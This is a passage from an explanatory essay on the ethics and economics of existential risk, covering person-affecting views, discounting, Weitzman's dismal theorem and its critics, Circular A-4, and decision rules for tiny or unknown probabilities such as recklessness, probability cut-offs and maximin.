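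Someone with this view can still care a lot about extinction, since a cut of one percentage point in its probability saves 83 million existing people in expectation. But the view can also favour taking the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when launching a superintelligent AI would lengthen the lives of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful AI would cure ageing and give them 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

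*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. This is a striking result from the author of maxipok, who would reject a gamble like that if future generations counted.

The threshold depends on how much existing people would gain. If the AI added only 20 years to their lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. If people discounted their own future years at 3% a year, it would fall from 97% to roughly 44%. Bostrom also finds that when delay makes the AI safer, waiting months or a few years is often better than launching immediately.

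Because the calculation compares averages, it would also justify a treatment that few would accept, one that killed 96% of people at once and gave 1,400 years each to the other 4%. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom is arguing for "abhorrent". In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply apparently by Bostrom says that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

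Parfit raised the best-known difficulty for person-affecting ethics. A policy of using up resources changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist. Those born into the poorer world would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed none of them, yet it seems wrong. Defenders can revise the view so that such policies count as wrong, but then they have to explain why future people's welfare matters while their existence does not.

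### Discounting the future

Another way to reduce the weight of the far future is to count each year for slightly less than the one before. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years of constant human welfare are worth about as much as 100 undiscounted years, so the total no longer reaches Bostrom's large numbers.

There are two different reasons for discounting future welfare. One is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this view because the date of a person's pain seems no more relevant to its importance than its location. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today would count as much as a billion deaths about 700 years from now. Defenders usually argue that people do care more about those close to them in time, and that without some discounting the present generation might owe nearly everything it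 has to later ones.

The other reason for discounting future benefits is that there may be nobody left to receive them. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle. Thorstad points out that high existential risk has much of the same effect as pure time preference without its moral awkwardness, since a constant 20% risk per century is equivalent to discounting at about 0.22% a year.

The right discount rate depends on how uncertain the risk of extinction is. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year to allow for it. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and 0.01% gives 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible expects 5,500 years, the same as with a known risk of 0.018% a year. Most of that figure comes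 from the lower estimate, so uncertainty about the risk is a reason to discount less. This uncertainty also raises the value of cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, but in the constant-risk model, cutting it by a fixed fraction *f* is still worth only *f* × *v*.

### Reasons that do not depend on future people

Some arguments against extinction do not rely on benefits to unborn people. Extinction would end every language, tradition and family line, and leave long projects such as science unfinished. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people's lives would lose much of their point if they knew that humanity would end soon after their deaths. A cancer researcher, for example, works partly for patients they will never meet.

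*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary people think in similar terms. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

Even on a person-affecting view, these considerations can make extinction much worse than a war that kills 99% of people. But their weight does not grow in proportion to the length of the future. The loss of all music, for example, is at most slightly worse if humanity would otherwise have lasted ten million centuries instead of ten thousand. These considerations therefore support giving extinction special weight, but not the claim that preventing it matters astronomically more than anything else.

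### Whether astronomical stakes crowd out present harms

If 10^16 lives depend on avoiding extinction, almost any good people can do for one another today looks negligible in comparison. Critics find it unacceptable that saving a child from malaria could count for so little. They also worry that a government convinced that everything is at stake might use this reasoning to justify mass surveillance or a war. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that research on existential risk needs to accommodate a wider range of values and account for the dangers of exceptional measures taken in the name of preventing catastrophe.

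The public seems to share some of this reluctance. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, about 63% of the Americans questioned agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority. Another group, asked to rank it against seven other issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A short course in expected value reasoning did not change people's priorities. These results suggest that many people do not accept such reasoning even after it is explained to them, though they do not settle what the priorities should be.

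One reply is that large stakes do not cancel other duties. Greaves and MacAskill restrict their version of the argument to decisions in which no serious moral constraint stands in the way, which excludes many of the measures that critics fear. Another reply is that the world spends very little on reducing these risks, less than it spends on ice cream according to Ord, and a modest increase would leave most malaria funding in place. But donors with a fixed sum must still choose between these risks and global health, and Thorstad notes that arguments about the far future have drawn charitable money away from the latter.

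A more conciliatory reply is that some of this work may be worth its cost for people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill, in a passage quoted by Reflective Altruism, suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone, the spending would save an expected 83,000 people alive today, at about 12,000 dollars each. Rich countries routinely spend far more to prevent a death at home, though the most effective global health charities probably spend less. If the chance were a hundred times smaller, the cost would be 1.2 million dollars per life, and the case for preferring this work to malaria nets would again depend on people who have not been born.

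## Cost-benefit analysis when the worst outcomes dominate

The cost per life of averting an AI catastrophe was calculated from a single probability and a single death toll, but most dangers can cause disasters of many sizes. A pandemic might kill a thousand people or a billion, so the expected loss is a total over disasters of every size, each weighted by its probability. Cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a policy if its benefits exceed its costs, works well if this total hardly changes as the analyst includes rarer and larger disasters. For some dangers, though, nearly all of the total comes from the rarest disasters.

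### Fat tails

Suppose the chance of losing more than a given amount halves with every extra unit of loss. The chance of losing more than 10 units is then about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of losing more than 100 is about 1 in 10^30. This distribution has a thin tail, and an analyst can safely ignore losses above 100.

In a distribution with a fat tail, extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow larger. For example, suppose the chance of losing more than *x* is *x*^(−*a*) for any *x* of at least 1, where a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. If *a* is 1, the chance of losing more than 100 is 1 in 100, and of losing more than a million, 1 in a million.

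If losses cannot exceed some cap *M*, perhaps because nothing would be left to lose, the expected loss is 1 plus the area under the curve *x*^(−*a*) between 1 and *M*.

| Exponent *a* | Expected loss | With a cap of a million | With a cap of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 1/*M* | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 + ln *M* | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.5 | 2√*M* − 1 | 1,999 | 63,245 |

The cap makes no difference in the top row. In the bottom row, raising it from a million to a billion makes the expected loss about 32 times as large, even though only one disaster in 1,000 exceeds a million. Two analysts who chose these two caps would agree about the other 999 disasters but recommend very different policies. For human extinction, the right cap depends partly on how much future generations count.

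### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of a danger. His argument combines a common assumption about welfare with a statistical fact.

Economists usually assume that extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the standard formula, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is consumption as a share of today's level and *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of today's level. The value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

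Nobody knows how much people will consume in two centuries. Many economic models assume that consumption growth follows a bell curve with a known spread. A bell curve has thin tails, so in these models the probability of an outcome falls fast enough, as outcomes get worse, to keep the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite.

In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. The true curve might be narrow or wide, so a careful forecaster averages over all the possible curves, and the wide ones account for most of the probability of extreme outcomes. The averaged distribution looks almost exactly like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. The tail shrinks with more data but stays fat after any finite number of observations.

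The last step multiplies the two quantities. Let *y* be the fall in the natural logarithm of consumption. As *y* grows, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, while with a fat tail the likelihood of such a fall shrinks only as a power of *y*. The following table illustrates this with *η* = 2, comparing a thin tail, where the relative likelihood is e^(−*y*²/2), with a fat one, where it is *y*^(−10).

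| *y* | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Value × likelihood, thin tail | Value × likelihood, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 490 million | 9 × 10^−14 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 2 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^−70 | 23,000 |

The products soon shrink toward zero with the thin tail, but with the fat tail they eventually grow without limit, so their sum is infinite. There is then no limit to how much present consumption people should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. Discounting future welfare at any fixed rate doesn't change the result, because a fixed fraction of an infinite amount is still infinite.

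For climate change, Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but he thought the uncertainty increased the expected loss because, other things being equal, the tail is fatter the less people know about it.

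### A floor on consumption

Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite amount, so he made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, comparable to starvation, below which society dies. To choose the level, he used research on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people will give up for a small reduction in their own risk of death. That value is roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. He thought the corresponding figure for a civilisation should be much higher, and tried 1,000 times.

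If *η* is 2, a value of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and a value of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. Using a value of 1,000, Weitzman calculated that society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. In his model, this share is *λq*/(1 + *λq*), where *λ* is the value and *q* is the chance of catastrophe.

| Value placed on survival, in multiples of consumption | Floor | Share worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
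|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Like the cap on losses in the earlier example, the floor removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, thought the theorem needed much stronger assumptions than Weitzman suggested. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) proposed a test for whether a tail matters. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault line after considering every earthquake likely to happen at least once a century. Its planners can then repeat the analysis with thousand-year and ten-thousand-year earthquakes. If the distance soon stops changing much, they can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there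 is no best policy, which is the case the dismal theorem describes.

Nordhaus mainly objected to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose there is a tiny chance that an asteroid will kill everyone, and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars. Under the standard formula, society should pay even if the chance is as small as 10^−1,000,000. Anyone who accepts this is close to following maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

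This is a good objection to the formula without a floor, but it barely affects the version with one. If survival is worth 1,000 times consumption, removing a 10^−10 chance of extinction is worth only a ten-millionth of consumption, or $10 million out of every $100 trillion. The two economists therefore agree that the loss is finite but disagree about how large and how likely it is.

Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. Using a simplified version of the theorem, he showed that the infinity appears only if *η* is at least one more than the exponent of the tail. He then examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all the disasters together and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. By these figures, *η* would have to be at least 3.4 for the infinity to appear, and Weitzman used 2. This evidence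 is less reassuring than it looks because the tail was fatter among the worst disasters, which matter most here, and because other economies were still working when these countries' output fell.

He also points out that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no action that anyone could take. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss.

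In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already answered Nordhaus's earlier paper criticising the theorem. He pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same utility formula, so if it gives absurd results for extreme losses, their conclusions are also in doubt. He accepted that a better way of combining the 22 studies might lower his tail probabilities, perhaps from 5% to 2%, but still found such numbers disturbing.

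Nordhaus had also expected people to learn as the climate changed and to correct course in time. Weitzman replied that by the time anyone was sure of a disaster, it might be too late to prevent it, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century, and about 20% after a thousand years.

Weitzman argued that if experts disagree and two models, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed, seem equally likely to be right, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly rejecting it would do far more harm. He compared this to buying fire insurance when one adviser recommends it and another calls it unnecessary. But anyone could use the same reasoning to justify action on a favourite danger by proposing a fat enough tail for it. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen dangers besides climate change were serious candidates, among them pandemics,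 asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He judged climate change more worrying than the others, partly on what he admitted was little more than intuition.

### Millner on the choice of welfare function

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorted the criticisms into three kinds and found only one convincing.

Critics of the first kind say that the infinity is irrelevant to policy. Even if the first extra unit sent to the future is infinitely valuable, the units after it are not, so the best amount to send is still finite. Millner replied that this works only if people can send resources to the future with certainty. When they can only change the odds, the problem may return. In his example, the probability of high temperatures falls as the power *g* of temperature, and consumption falls as the power *γ*. Expected welfare is finite only if

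*g > 1 + γ(η − 1)*

With *g* = 2, which some climate research supports, and *γ* = 2, as in Nordhaus's model, *η* has to be below 1.5. If damage rises as steeply as Weitzman later estimated, with *γ* at about 6.7, *η* has to be below 1.15.

The second kind of criticism denies that the tail is fat. Millner granted that physics may limit how much the Earth can warm by any given date. But standard models assume people can still consume something at any temperature, even one they couldn't survive. If consumption instead reaches zero at some temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes expected welfare infinitely bad for an *η* of 1 or more, whether or not the tail is fat.

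Millner thought the real problem was the utility function. He proposed a formula that makes zero consumption only finitely bad, with one parameter, *ν*, controlling how bad. In a fat-tailed example, raising *ν* from 0.001 to 1 cut the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it above 1 made little further difference. Choosing *ν* is therefore an ethical judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be, which climate data cannot settle.

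Millner also argued that once utility has a lower limit, very improbable outcomes cannot change which policy is best. This is true for small enough probabilities, but how small depends on the limit. Weitzman's floor also sets a lower limit, and the amount worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk still rose from 33% to 98% of consumption when that floor was moved.

Applying the analysis to a whole society raises two further problems. First, even if no individual regards catastrophe as infinitely bad, adding up everyone's welfare can give an infinite loss, because the total may depend on a tiny minority who are extremely averse to risk. Small public budgets for asteroid defence therefore do not show that society as a whole puts a low value on preventing disaster. Second, Weitzman's formula assumes the population stays the same as average consumption falls towards zero, even though most people would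 be dead by then. Millner preferred to add up how far each person's welfare is above a fixed level. This reduces the influence of catastrophes on the total, but it requires a view about whether a smaller population is itself a loss.

### When there are several catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that analyzing one danger at a time, as this section has so far, can mislead even when every probability is known and no tail is fat. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. With *η* = 2, welfare is −1/*C* today plus −1/*C* at the later date. Society would then be willing to pay 40% to prevent either one, so both projects pass a cost-benefit test.

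| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing both catastrophes is better than doing nothing, but preventing only one is best. After paying for the first project, people are poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They would then pay only 33% to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than the second project costs.

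Dealing with the most serious danger first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing one large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the risk of the large one, even though society should choose the large one if it could prevent only one.

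These results depend on the projects being expensive. The ordinary test works well when there are only a few projects and their costs are tiny compared with the economy. The world spends so little on preventing existential catastrophes that it is far from having to choose which ones to prevent for this reason. Many moderately priced projects could still create the problem. If each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should stop after about 17, however many remain.

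The example also leaves out extinction, which can reverse one of its conclusions. Martin and Pindyck found that the threat of a second catastrophe makes people willing to pay more to prevent the first, because the second would leave them poorer and less able to bear another loss. In Thorstad's model of extinction, later dangers make preventing the first one less valuable, because they shorten the future that prevention saves.

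### Circular A-4

American regulators faced some of these questions when revising Circular A-4, the guidance that tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of new rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued it in 2003. In January 2021 President Biden asked OMB for ways to update regulatory review and promote, among other things, the interests of future generations.

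*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed using the revision to add guidance on catastrophic and existential risks. It found no public cost-benefit assessment in which a regulator put a value on reducing pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile artificial general intelligence. The Supreme Court had let agencies round a small, uncertain risk of disaster down to zero in some cases. The legal research institute LawAI (2023) also asked OMB to cover catastrophic and existential risks, citing evidence that people tend to underestimate unlikely disasters with very large effects.

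Phillips-Robins wanted agencies to put numbers on these risks instead of relying on a general rule of precaution. Some economists object that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a catastrophic pandemic or for robots subjugating humanity. He replied that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one, just as someone at a crossing must either walk or wait. This shows that regulators cannot avoid deciding, but it does not make the probability behind their decision accurate. Because of fat tails, he also wanted agencies to explain their reasoning in words whenever a result depended on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

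One practical objection is that if moving a floor from 1% to 0.01% of consumption can triple the justified cost of a rule, an agency can defend almost any rule by choosing the floor. Other critics, including the pro-market Competitive Enterprise Institute in *CEI Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023), objected more generally to the draft's treatment of uncertainty.

OMB issued the final version of Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023. It applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most other final rules from the start of 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). OMB rescinded it in February 2025, so it governed new proposals for less than a year (Dudley, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025). The economist Joseph Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, still argued for a revision,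 with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

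## Decision rules for tiny and for unknown probabilities

Multiplying the harm from a disaster by its probability can cause problems when the probability is so small that only the enormous stakes keep the disaster in the calculation, or when nobody knows the probability.

### A chain of attractive deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the trouble with tiny probabilities through a bargain with the devil. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years, again cutting the probability by 0.1%, and continues in the same way.

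| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each ticket has 9.99 times the expected value of the one before, and turning down ten times as much life because of a 0.1% cut in its probability seems overcautious. Yet someone who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a certain year of life for a ticket that will almost certainly fail, in which case they die that night.

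One response is to take the last ticket over the first. This is recklessness, which means preferring an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain to any sure thing. Another is to refuse one of the trades, however large the new prize is. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The only other response is to approve of every trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

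The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the story. If a person is not timid, some larger prize will always make up for a slight enough cut in probability. A finite series of these cuts can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero, and the person prefers the new ticket at every step. By transitivity, they must prefer the last ticket to the first, so they are reckless.

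The same argument works for losses. Someone reckless about losses would accept the certainty of a terrible harm to avoid a one-in-10^21 chance of a sufficiently larger one. Someone timid about losses might prefer a 10% chance of losing a trillion lives to a 10.01% chance of losing a billion. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for losses than for gains, because additional bad lives do not seem to matter less as their number grows.

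### What each answer costs

Suppose someone prefers each ticket to the one before but prefers the first to the last. They would pay the devil a penny for each trade and one more penny to get the first ticket back. After paying 50,001 pennies, they would hold the ticket they started with. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it as a sign of irrational preferences (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, although they leave the full debate to others.

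Reckless people are easy to exploit in a different way. In a story that Kosonen retells, a stranger in a pub warns Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. He says that a brewery that supplies the pub also develops vaccines, but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. He has forgotten his wallet, so he asks Pascal to buy him a pint. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but if the whole future of humanity counts, even a minute chance that the story is true could make the pint worth buying.

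A reckless person also has to prefer some gambles to every result those gambles can produce. Consider a lottery that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite, though every result is finite. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives would give up any result, even a trillion lives, for another draw that will probably create no more than four. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless person faces some gamble like this, unless they reject the even more basic principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if it never turns out worse.

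Infinite payoffs make this worse. If a large enough finite gain at tiny odds can outweigh any sure thing, an infinite gain does so at any probability above zero. Nordhaus raised the same worry about losses when he objected to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad.

Defenders of recklessness can reply that people have no reliable feel for such numbers. People who promise vast rewards are usually frauds, and suspicion of them may carry over to imaginary cases where the odds are fixed and known. Recklessness is also hard to avoid for anyone unsure which theory of value is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if such people weigh the theories by expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

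The most natural way to be timid is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. For someone who maximises expected value, being timid about gains is the same as believing that value has an upper limit. Weitzman's floor on consumption and Millner's utility function put a similar limit on losses.

But limits on value produce odd choices even at ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is close to the best possible outcome, and a fair coin will decide between that and one hour of misery. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10^80 years in exchange for adding one second to the misery. A person who believes in the limit may have to refuse, because the extra years add almost no value, less than the extra second of misery takes away.

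The value of a good deed would also depend on unrelated events. If many excellent lives were lived in remote galaxies long ago, the world's value may already be near its upper limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost nothing, which Beckstead and Thomas consider absurd.

Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that reckless people cannot consistently ignore distant lives either. The argument adds an extra coin toss to the lottery W. Lottery X creates one life on heads, and one fewer than twice the result of W on tails. Lottery Y swaps heads and tails. X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on, always one fewer than W at the same odds. So W is better than X, and for the same reason better than Y.

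If distant lives make no difference, W here and W in another galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there. But however the coins land, X and Y together create 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W lives, as many as the two copies of W. So the principle that distant lives never matter is false, at least if only the number of happy lives counts. Russell shows that weaker versions of the principle can still support recklessness, but he concludes that he does not know whether recklessness is correct and calls all the consistent views "very strange".

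### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea. Smith thinks that rational people may ignore such probabilities, and Monton thinks that they should. Kosonen examines several versions of the proposal and the cut-offs its supporters have suggested. The last column shows how many of the devil's trades someone with each cut-off would accept.

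| Proposed by | Cut-off | Reason | Trades accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore | 9,205 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day | 11,876 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | He treats 50 tails in a row as impossible | About 35,200 |

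Monton accepts that the choice of cut-off is partly subjective. But someone who uses his example cut-off would give up a guaranteed year of life for about one chance in 2 quadrillion of winning a gamble, which seems hardly less reckless than accepting slightly worse odds. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 they would stop much earlier, but they would also ignore dangers that many people think worth preventing, such as an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century, which Ord estimates at 1 in a million.

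The probability of an outcome also depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years is 1 in 1,000, which is above every cut-off in the table. If extinction on each day counts as a separate outcome, the average probability is about 1 in 37 million, and both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore it. If each millisecond counts separately, the average is about 1 in 3 quadrillion, and Monton would ignore it too. Someone could dismiss any danger in this way, even one that is nearly certain.

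One repair, called tail discounting, is to rank all outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the extreme ends. Extinction then counts if the total probability of outcomes at least that bad is above the cut-off, however finely anyone divides the century. But tiny differences in probability near the cut-off can be decisive. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under this rule, creating one life with a probability slightly above the cut-off would be at least as good as creating 10^80 lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below it. Kosonen adds that people who follow the rule are open to a money pump of their own, because combining several gambles into one can push probabilities below the cut-off.

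Small probabilities also add up. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but likely to hit somebody. If each person ignores the tiny risk to themselves, everyone welcomes the shot because it is exciting.

### Which arguments about AI depend on tiny probabilities

Most published estimates of the danger from AI are above all of these cut-offs. Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Even 1 in 1,000, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as very conservative, is ten times Buffon's cut-off. A government programme that halved a risk of 1 in 1,000 would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. Officials who accept such figures can decide what to do without settling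 whether recklessness is right.

The debate matters more for individuals and small projects, because the chance that one person's contribution prevents a catastrophe is far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. In the example from Greaves and MacAskill, a billion dollars buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Condorcet would count that chance, but Buffon would ignore it. If the chance shrinks in proportion to the money, a gift of 1,000 dollars buys a 1 in 100 billion chance. Only Monton would count that, and he would ignore the chance from a gift below about five cents.

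If every donor reasoned like Buffon, nobody would give, even if their gifts together would have a good chance of success. Kosonen illustrates this with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. There are many defence systems, and each has a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group. But then an operator should fire if there are others and do nothing if alone, even though the equipment and the odds are the same in both cases and the others may be far away and beyond anyone's influence.

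Arguments that start from the size of the future are the most exposed to these cut-offs. Bostrom's cut in risk of one-millionth of one percentage point is a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference, which Buffon and Condorcet would dismiss. Russell quotes an older argument of Bostrom's on which cutting the risk by 1 in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives, and nobody in the table would count a chance that small. The dispute over the time of perils, a short period of danger followed by lasting safety, could also depend on the cut-off. If that story has a 1% chance of being true, as in the example based on Chappell's reply, it is well above every cut-off. If its probability is as low as Thorstad thinks it is for most detailed stories about the far future, only a reckless person would act on it.

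### Maximin

All this assumes that someone can state the probability. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that a risk people can measure is very different from an uncertainty they cannot. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years as examples.

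One rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For example, a government might have to choose between allowing a new AI system without conditions and restricting it.

| Choice | If the AI is harmless | If the AI is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 60 | −50 | −50 |

A government that follows maximin restricts the system, because losing 50 is better than losing 1,000. One that maximises expected value would restrict it only if it put the chance of danger above about 4%. Maximin looks sensible here, but it would still favour restriction if the worst outcome of allowing the system were −51. The government would then give up a possible gain of 40 to avoid an extra loss of 1.

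The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, defended it only for cases where people have no reliable probabilities, where they care little about gains beyond what the rule secures, and where the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to reconstruct the precautionary principle in environmental policy, adding that the threat must be realistic.

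Sunstein proposed a weaker rule in 2006, alongside his principle about irreversible harm. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. He argued that people often fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, even when they know the odds, and that regulators cannot calculate an expected loss when nobody knows the odds. He did not think regulators should always eliminate the worst case, because doing so sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

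In later work on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein considered whether maximin could be rational and addressed the main objections to it. One is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial, since nobody needs a theory to justify giving up almost nothing to avoid a disaster. Sunstein agreed that real decisions rarely involve such a small sacrifice. Eliminating every worst case from AI, for example, would mean giving up very large gains in health, safety and wealth.

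Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely afraid of risk would follow maximin. They argue that nobody sensible would reject a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, if the alternative were a 60% chance of something very bad and a 40% chance of something worse. Sunstein replies that this example supplies the probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for cases where nobody has them. Milton Friedman denied that such cases exist, arguing that people's choices always reveal what they think the odds are. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that would not mean the dogs know the odds.

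The objection he takes most seriously is that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a probability lies within some range, perhaps between 1% and 5%, and a range can be enough to settle a decision. For example, if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the benefits exceed the cost whatever the probabilities are. But in the AI example, a range of 1% to 5% would not settle the decision, because the break-even point of about 4% lies inside it.

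Maximin also gives poor guidance when there are many dangers. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious harms it knew were 90% likely. Sunstein concludes that the rule makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and little is lost by avoiding that option. This requires a rough sense of how bad each outcome would be, but no probabilities. If the worst outcomes are similar and one option has a far better best outcome, he would choose that option.

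### When precaution is also dangerous

Precaution can also lead to a catastrophe. Suppose the government in the example restricts AI and then faces an engineered pandemic that only an advanced AI system could have helped to stop. If that loss is also 1,000, both choices have the same worst outcome, and maximin no longer favours either.

A defender of the restrictions can reply that this story is far-fetched and that Gardiner's rule covers only realistic threats. But deciding which threats are realistic requires judging how likely they are, and the main attraction of maximin was that it did not require such judgements. A government that follows the rule therefore still needs at least a rough idea of the odds to decide which outcomes to consider.

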